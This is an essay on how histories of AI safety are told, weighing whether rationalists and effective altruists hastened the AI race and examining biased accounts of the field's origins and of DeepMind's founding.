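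Much of the harshest criticism of the rationalist community comes from its own members, who publish it where their colleagues will read it. This is a virtue, and many academic fields have less of it. I would give the rationalists modest credit for the field's reasoning, mainly because they made it normal to state probabilities and argue about them openly. A randomised trial could change that judgment. The organisers of an oversubscribed rationality workshop could admit applicants by lottery, then compare the forecasts of those who got in with those of applicants who didn't.

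### Blame for the race

Anyone who gives the rationalists credit for the good they caused also has to blame them for any harm they caused. The most serious charge is that their warnings about powerful AI persuaded people to build it.

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or general AI.) He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is a good witness on OpenAI because he helped start it, but he had no direct part in founding DeepMind. He may also have enjoyed making the remark, because Yudkowsky was publicly warning that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed. Even if Yudkowsky's writing did influence the decision to start OpenAI, rich people in Silicon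 Valley had other reasons to want a rival laboratory in 2015, since neural networks were improving fast and Google was hiring many of the best researchers.

henryaj, who argues that it may have been worse to be right about AI, concentrates on what worried people did after they joined the companies. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned models that merely continued a text into assistants that people would pay for. A small group of effective altruists also worked out early how predictably language models improve with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

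henryaj compares them with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same, and he pushed the American government to build the bomb only when he thought Germany was building one. In the case of AI, it isn't obvious that anyone else was about to spend millions on training language models. henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Most of the people accused here were effective altruists, so even if the charge is right, less of the blame belongs to the rationalists.

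Critics on the EA Forum have made a longer case against Anthropic's founders. Four of the founders co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on how models improve with scale. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. His team then published its results, which competitors could learn from. Even so, Google's managers refused to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them, and Chinese investors waited too. The critics conclude that OpenAI brought something like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that it might not have built it without Amodei's circle.

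This is good evidence that the race could have started later. It is weaker evidence about who started it, because Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, who were at least as important to OpenAI's language models, did not come from the safety community. The critics concede this. A late start might also have gained less time than it seems, because chips get cheaper every year and companies that started late could have caught up quickly. If the first model like GPT-3 had been trained in 2023 instead of 2020, and cheaper chips had then let the industry cover the next six years' progress in four and a half, the industry would have reached 2026's capabilities in mid-2027. The three-year delay would have gained a year and a half.

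Those extra months might also have been less useful. Some rationalists argue that without safety-minded founders, engineers would have treated a model's strange behaviour as ordinary bugs, and nobody would have been looking for signs of deception. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient belief for people who helped to start the race. Events could easily have gone another way. For example, governments might have regulated AI earlier if they had seen it as ordinary office technology and nobody had been telling them that it would decide which country ruled the world.

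The field is divided over whether it is good that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist. Five of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought it was probably bad. The safety researcher Daniel Filan said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and made politicians pay attention.

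I think the rationalists and effective altruists together probably brought today's AI forward by one to three years, and the field of AI safety by more than that. A useful chatbot makes money, so once any company had built one, others would have copied it. Nobody could make money from research on controlling a superintelligence, so there were fewer people to take the place of the field's founders.

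This estimate is less certain than the others, and company records could change it. If Google's or Meta's managers had approved a language model as large as GPT-3 before they saw GPT-3 itself, the safety community would deserve little of the blame. The community would deserve more if OpenAI's early emails showed that its founders had no interest in building general AI until they read Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

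## How each use bends the history

Estimating how much of the field the rationalists built takes surveys, grant records and a fair amount of guesswork. People who bring up the field's origins in an argument seldom do that research. They tell a short story that tends to leave out whatever would weaken their argument. Some of these stories contain factual errors, as the Stanford Review's did, while others are misleading even though every sentence in them is true.

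### Four short histories

Writers make different choices for different readers. Burden and colleagues wrote for a scholarly book, and the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote *A Field Guide to AI Safety* (2023) for the magazine *Asterisk*. Roytburg and Miller needed less than a page of background for their study of co-authorship. In October 2026 the news agency AFP explained effective altruism (EA) to readers of The Standard.

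| Account | Starts with | Also names | Leaves out of the early history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden and colleagues | Turing, after a nod to *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler | Good, Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom | Wiener, the extropians list |
| Piper | Turing in 1951 | Good, Vinge, the Extropians, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Karnofsky, Christiano | Wiener, EA by name |
| Roytburg and Miller | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", EA | Everyone before Bostrom |
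| The Standard | Peter Singer in 1972 | Karnofsky, William MacAskill, Bankman-Fried, Yudkowsky, Coxon | Turing, Wiener, Good, Bostrom, the transhumanists |

None of the four finds room for Wiener, whose warning about badly chosen goals was clearer than anything in Turing or Good.

AFP had a good reason to start with Singer, because its subject was a movement about giving. But a reader who took the article for a history of worry about AI would conclude that the worry grew out of charity. Piper starts with Turing to answer people who call the risk of extinction a fringe concern, and writes that today's luminaries are "restating a worry that has been around as long as computers". Piper is right about the age of the worry, and is more candid than most people who quote Turing in adding straight away that the field trying to solve the problem was a fringe one until very recently.

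Roytburg and Miller write that the safety paradigm "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". A history that starts there leaves out several decades. In 1970 Good wanted an association set up to discuss safeguards for superintelligent machines, and he hoped the discussion would be thorough by 1980. In 1982 he proposed giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical and letting it work out general theories from them. Some researchers now hope to teach machines human values in much the same way. Marvin Minsky warned in 1984 that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead a powerful machine to put its own goals ahead of ours. From the early 1990s a few philosophers and computer scientists also wrote about machine ethics, the study of how to make ordinary machines behave well, though they and the futurists mostly ignored one another.

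In 2006, Yudkowsky made the same choice of starting date when he wrote that, as far as he could discern, there were "no existing major works to cite" on his topic. This was fair if "major" meant a long treatment of how to make a superintelligence friendly, but a reader would not have guessed that Good had sketched a design for an ethical machine more than twenty years earlier.

Newspapers may choose a starting date because it makes a good scene. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its account of how "the artificial intelligence fuse was lit" at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, where Google's Larry Page was a guest. This opening presents AI as the business of a few billionaires, and DeepMind was already five years old by then.

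### One founder for a whole field

Roytburg and Miller describe the origins of AI ethics and AI safety differently. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics, and don't name a founder. For AI safety, they name Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and connect later research on unwanted side effects to Bostrom's paperclips and research on cheating on rewards to Yudkowsky's scenarios. Readers could easily conclude that AI safety, unlike AI ethics, is based on two men's opinions rather than on academic disciplines.

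They also credit Yudkowsky with the view that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. He does hold that view now, but he founded his institute to hasten superintelligence, so his present view can't explain how the institute began.

Kleske's introduction to the rationalist movement, *Rationalists* (2026), traces the "intellectual DNA" of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the movement. He calls Yudkowsky's essays its "foundational scripture" and LessWrong the place where people write its theology. These religious terms help to make Yudkowsky stand for everyone in it, because readers may expect a religion with a scripture to have a prophet.

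In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a rationalist objects that the right ideas for describing something new needn't resemble the hopes and fears of old religions. The speaker suspects that Yudkowsky had to "back up", write the essays and create a subculture because people kept making this comparison, and that he might otherwise have concentrated on his institute. If so, Kleske has part of the story backwards, because outsiders' refusal to take the subject seriously helped produce the inward-looking community he describes.

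Still, some of the religious language comes from people in AI rather than from opponents. Sebastian Mallaby spent years interviewing people in the field for a biography of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. In an interview with Tim Ferriss, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, he described an evening at an OpenAI retreat when Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told his colleagues that they might one day build a dangerous AI, and burned an effigy of it in a fire pit. Mallaby thinks people use religious words because they find the subject too mysterious to understand in any other way.

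Accounts that name a single founder also tend to misidentify his followers. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, places Yudkowsky among people "who called themselves Rationalists or, in later years, effective altruists". This implies that one movement changed its name, when in fact the two began separately. AFP more accurately called rationalism a "neighboring movement".

In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer admits that a 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both expected superhuman machines, but Kurzweil was much more confident that humanity would remain in control. Kleske's grouping of Yudkowsky with the three companies obscures a bigger disagreement. Even if the companies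 do owe something to Yudkowsky, he now wants governments to stop the companies' work, which a reader would not expect from "They share an origin story."

### The past as a road to the present

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield criticised colleagues who told English history as steady progress towards the liberties of their own time. They sorted people of the past into those who had helped this progress and those who had hindered it. One of his examples was religious liberty, which such historians credited to the Protestant reformers. Neither Luther nor his Catholic opponents had wanted it, and Butterfield thought it emerged from the long conflict between the two sides.

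Rationalists often tell their own history in the way Butterfield disliked, dividing people into those who saw AI coming and those who laughed. *Book Review*, a 2026 post on the blog Millicosm about Mallaby's biography, describes the circle around Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the theorist Marcus Hutter as "the scene that would one day include" DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, MIRI and the blog itself. The phrase "would one day" treats these people as important because of companies that nobody had yet founded. It is also wrong about MIRI, which had existed under its earlier name since 2000.

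A historian who followed Butterfield would look for results that nobody intended. Most safety researchers now run experiments on neural networks, which neither early advocates such as Yudkowsky nor their doubters planned. The field took this form partly because machine-learning researchers read the early warnings, found some of them worth studying, and thought MIRI was taking the wrong approach.

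This way of telling history also makes it easy to remember only the forecasts that came true. In 2026, Mallaby told Ferriss that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had made an "unbelievably spot on prediction" in 2009 that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. Legg may well turn out to be right, given how fast AI has improved, but 2030 was still years away when Mallaby said this.

At the end of 2011 Legg also expected to see an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems it hadn't met before. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that did each of these things separately, but no single system did them all. A fair account of Legg's foresight would include both forecasts and would not yet treat the one about 2030 as fully correct.

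### Drawing a line around the science

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe their work to set it apart from something else. In "Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science" (1983), he examined the speeches of the Victorian physicist John Tyndall. When Tyndall was competing with the clergy for authority, he stressed that science was practical and rested on facts, but when he was competing with engineers, he stressed that it was theoretical and that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake. He could defend both descriptions, and he chose the one that excluded the rivals he was facing.

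Safety researchers at AI companies have rivals on two sides as well. When they want other computer scientists to respect their work, they stress experiments, as Amodei and his co-authors did in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by placing MIRI among the "futurists". When they want governments to act, they describe dangers that no experiment can yet demonstrate, and these sound much more like the dangers MIRI describes. This needn't be dishonest, since experiments and speculation are both part of the work. Gieryn argues that the audience affects which part of a field's work people call the real science.

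Burden and colleagues draw a similar line, though they write as historians of the field. They promise to show it "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". They say that much of the thinking in the 2000s took place in new "online communities and research centres", and they go on to discuss Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's. But they don't name the communities, and they don't mention the extropians list, although their two main figures, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, both belonged to it.

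The chapter doesn't leave out everything embarrassing. It reports that the astronomer Martin Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to the Christian Rapture. But the field can distance itself from two well-known authors more easily than from a mailing list. If the chapter included the list, readers would learn that the speculators and the founders of the discipline were to a large extent the same people, and the field's maturity would look more like the same people working in a new setting.

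### An ancestor for one's opponents

For years, social psychology textbooks named the French philosopher Auguste Comte as the field's founder, relying on Gordon Allport's historical chapter in its standard handbook. For "History, Origin Myth and Ideology" (1974), the psychologist and historian of science Franz Samelson went back to Comte's writings and found that the science Comte had planned had little in common with what social psychologists did. He called the story an origin myth. It gave a young science a distinguished ancestor, which made its current approach look like the fulfilment of an old and respected plan. The story left out that Comte had also founded a religion with himself as its high priest.

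Critics of AI safety use the same method, but they link the field to Galton and Julian Huxley to discredit it, whereas Comte was invoked for prestige. The evidence that anybody passed the ideas on is just as thin. Samelson checked such claims by reading the ancestor and asking what the descendants had actually taken from him. It is fair to apply the same check to Gebru and Torres.

Allport's story spread because textbook writers don't usually redo the research for the first page. Origin stories about AI safety spread the same way. Gebru and Torres wrote a polemic, and opponents dispute its history. Two years later, Silva and Oduro used its account of a eugenics lineage as background for their study of conference papers.

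Even a careful citation can make a historical claim look better supported than it is. Roytburg and Miller write that EA heavily influences the field, but the only work they cite in that sentence is one by Bostrom on the importance of preventing extinction. Bostrom's work can show what longtermists believe but not how much they influenced anyone's research, and a reader who sees the reference may not notice the difference.

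### The founding of DeepMind

Accounts of DeepMind, which Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, show several of these distortions. Critics cite the company's history to show that the AI race grew out of a cult. Rationalists cite it to show that they were there at the beginning, while the company itself has mostly preferred to talk about science.

Of the three founders, Legg had the clearest ties to the movement. He told TIME that he first predicted human-level AI while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took the prediction seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland under Hutter. His thesis won a research award from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to Live Forever Club's profile *Shane Legg*. He then went to University College London, where he met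 Hassabis.

Mallaby described to Ferriss a video of Legg's 2009 lecture. Legg explains that algorithms, data and computers are all improving and that an intelligence explosion is on the way. Then, smiling excitedly, he says it may be threatening and people may be unable to control it. When someone in the audience points out that he hasn't offered a remedy, Legg giggles and replies, "How do we stop it?" But shortly before DeepMind began, he did suggest an approach in an online discussion. A parent organisation would back several promising AI teams and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once one team started to make serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible.

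Legg knew the people around the Singularity Institute and shared their main worry, but that doesn't make him Yudkowsky's pupil. By his own account he got his forecast from Kurzweil, and he learned his theory of machine intelligence from Hutter.

Hassabis came from outside the scene, and the Millicosm *Book Review* calls Legg his link to it. At 12 or 13, Hassabis was among the best chess players in the world for his age. He later wrote the software for a computer game that sold millions of copies and ran his own games studio before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. He had already learned that British investors could do little for him. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that when Hassabis asked one of them to fund the games studio in the late 1990s, the investor gave him far too much to drink at lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader.

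In 2010 Hassabis and Legg went to San Francisco for the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. According to the Millicosm review, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Peter Thiel. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis didn't mention his company at first. He told Thiel, a strong chess player, that chess is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel was intrigued, Mallaby said, and invited him to his house the following day, where Hassabis pitched the company and came away with about $2 million for half of it.

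The evidence for Yudkowsky's introduction is fairly good. The accounts don't contradict each other, but they aren't independent. The blogger was reviewing Mallaby's book, and Mallaby relied heavily on interviews with Hassabis. Sam Altman's tweet crediting Yudkowsky adds little, because Altman wasn't involved.

Critics focus on the Summit. LittleSis records that Yudkowsky hosted it, that Thiel funded it, and that Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing. Torres gives both Hassabis and Legg a long history in the movement. This is accurate for Legg, but for Hassabis the evidence here is only a friendship with Legg and a trip to raise money. The critics' version leaves out Hassabis's work in games and neuroscience and his earlier company, so he seems to have got the idea at the Summit, when he only found an investor there.

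The Millicosm blogger includes more of the facts and draws a different lesson, that the scene supplied the conviction and the company faltered when its leader didn't share enough of it. The blogger describes Legg as a true believer long before he met Hassabis, calls the Summit "a convention for believers", and says Google DeepMind has fallen behind because Hassabis "wasn't visionary enough". But this doesn't explain Thiel's own reasons. According to another *Book review* of the biography, on LessWrong, Thiel was comfortable investing partly because so few others would, and by late 2012 he had stopped because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby remembers a plainer objection, that Thiel's partners wanted to know where the product was. Neither reason involves foresight about dangerous machines. The blogger also doesn't dwell on the fact, awkward for rationalists, that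 the field's best-known pessimist helped finance the first of the companies he now wants to stop.

The Live Forever Club profile, written like an official biography, gives the version that suits the company. It presents the founding idea as a "shared curiosity in AI's potential to positively impact society". That is a strange description of Legg's curiosity, since he had been lecturing about machines that people might not be able to control. The profile's account of the founding leaves out Thiel, Yudkowsky and any mention of danger. It does mention the Canadian prize, but only a reader who already knew the history would notice it.

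Hassabis gave Mallaby a great deal of access, and although Mallaby is nobody's spokesman, his short version of the history leans the same way. It begins with Hassabis at four, looking at a chessboard, and chess wins over Thiel. When Mallaby described that meeting to the Council on Foreign Relations, he left out both Legg and Yudkowsky. Yet he told Ferriss that Legg's lecture "caused the foundation of DeepMind". Mallaby can evidently give either founder the leading part, depending on the question.

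How much Yudkowsky's introduction mattered depends on whether Hassabis could have found the money elsewhere. Mallaby says there was "no plan B" and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest. But a passage of his book that Ferriss read aloud mentions David Gammon, an eccentric financier who had come closer than anyone else to backing Hassabis. Gammon thought building general AI was like "finding God's algorithm". Hassabis had already founded one company in a country with almost no venture capital, so he would probably have kept trying to found this one, perhaps a year or two later and with less money. Yudkowsky can fairly take credit, or blame, for the company's early start, but its purpose came from Hassabis and Legg.

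### Mistakes and omissions

Factual errors are easier to deal with. Kleske writes that Yudkowsky published his essays on LessWrong between 2006 and 2009, but most of them first appeared on *Overcoming Bias*. He also dates the SL4 mailing list to 2001, a year late. Piper describes the Singularity Institute and MIRI as two nonprofits that Yudkowsky founded in succession, but they are one organisation under two names. Piper also credits Good's 1965 paper with the first scenario of runaway machine intelligence, but Good had published the idea in 1959, and the science-fiction writer John W. Campbell had written a story about a machine that keeps improving itself in 1935.

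Correcting all of these errors would not change the strength of Kleske's or Piper's argument. The error in LittleSis matters more because treating rationalists and effective altruists as one movement makes everything Bankman-Fried did with EA's blessing count against Yudkowsky, who had a separate organisation and different priorities. Torres's claim about Hassabis also matters because it presents a man looking for investors as a member of the movement. That claim is better described as unsupported than false, since old emails could still confirm it.

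Nobody can correct a selective history in the same way, because every short history leaves out nearly everything. A useful test is whether adding a missing fact would change a reader's conclusion. If Roytburg and Miller had mentioned Wiener, their readers would not think the field began with two men. A company profile that mentioned Thiel and the Summit would make readers wonder what else the company owed to that circle. Burden and colleagues mention an obscure article called "The Ignorance Explosion", but leaving it out would not have misled anyone.

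Omissions don't always serve the writer. Piper quotes Good's sentence about the last invention but leaves out its proviso that the machine be docile. Burden and colleagues quote the whole sentence. The proviso would have helped Piper show that the founders of computing worried about the dangers of AI. Piper probably just wanted a shorter quotation. A critic who assumes that every gap in a rival's history is deliberate makes the same mistake as the people who inferred a conspiracy from a list of grants.

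### What a fairer history would use

The archives of the extropians list and SL4 would be a good place to start, because people wrote those messages before anyone knew how things would turn out. They include failed predictions as well as good ones, and the arguments of people who later lost interest. They could also show when Legg and Yudkowsky first discussed AI, and how far they disagreed. But the archives overrepresent people who liked to post, and omit anyone who read the lists for years without posting, even if that person went on to found a company.

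Grant records help with a different problem: famous books and essays get too much of the attention. *Timeline of AI safety* is a useful model because it goes year by year and records events that few people would include in an origin story. For 2018 it lists a newsletter, a podcast, the opening of the Alignment Forum, new research groups and a fund that began making grants on a more regular schedule. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. A more regular grant schedule, for example, would matter a great deal to a researcher deciding whether to leave a university job.

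A historian could test some of the claims about influence by tracing citations. They could collect every paper on, say, whether a machine would let people switch it off, and count how many have references that lead back to a LessWrong post, to Wiener, or to ordinary control engineering. The results would need careful reading, because researchers sometimes cite a famous name out of politeness, or learn an idea on a forum and cite the respectable paper that repeated it. Comparing the citations with what the researchers had posted online would catch some of those cases.

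Interviews can fill in what nobody wrote down, if they go beyond the ten or so people journalists always call. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports more opposition to the field's standard views than its interviewer expected. A historian should also talk to people who turned down safety jobs, researchers in machine ethics who never heard from the futurists, and extropians who decided the subject was a waste of time. For DeepMind, the most useful interviews might be with Gammon and the other investors who didn't fund it in 2010. If some of them were close to changing their minds, Yudkowsky's introduction made less difference than his admirers or critics suppose.
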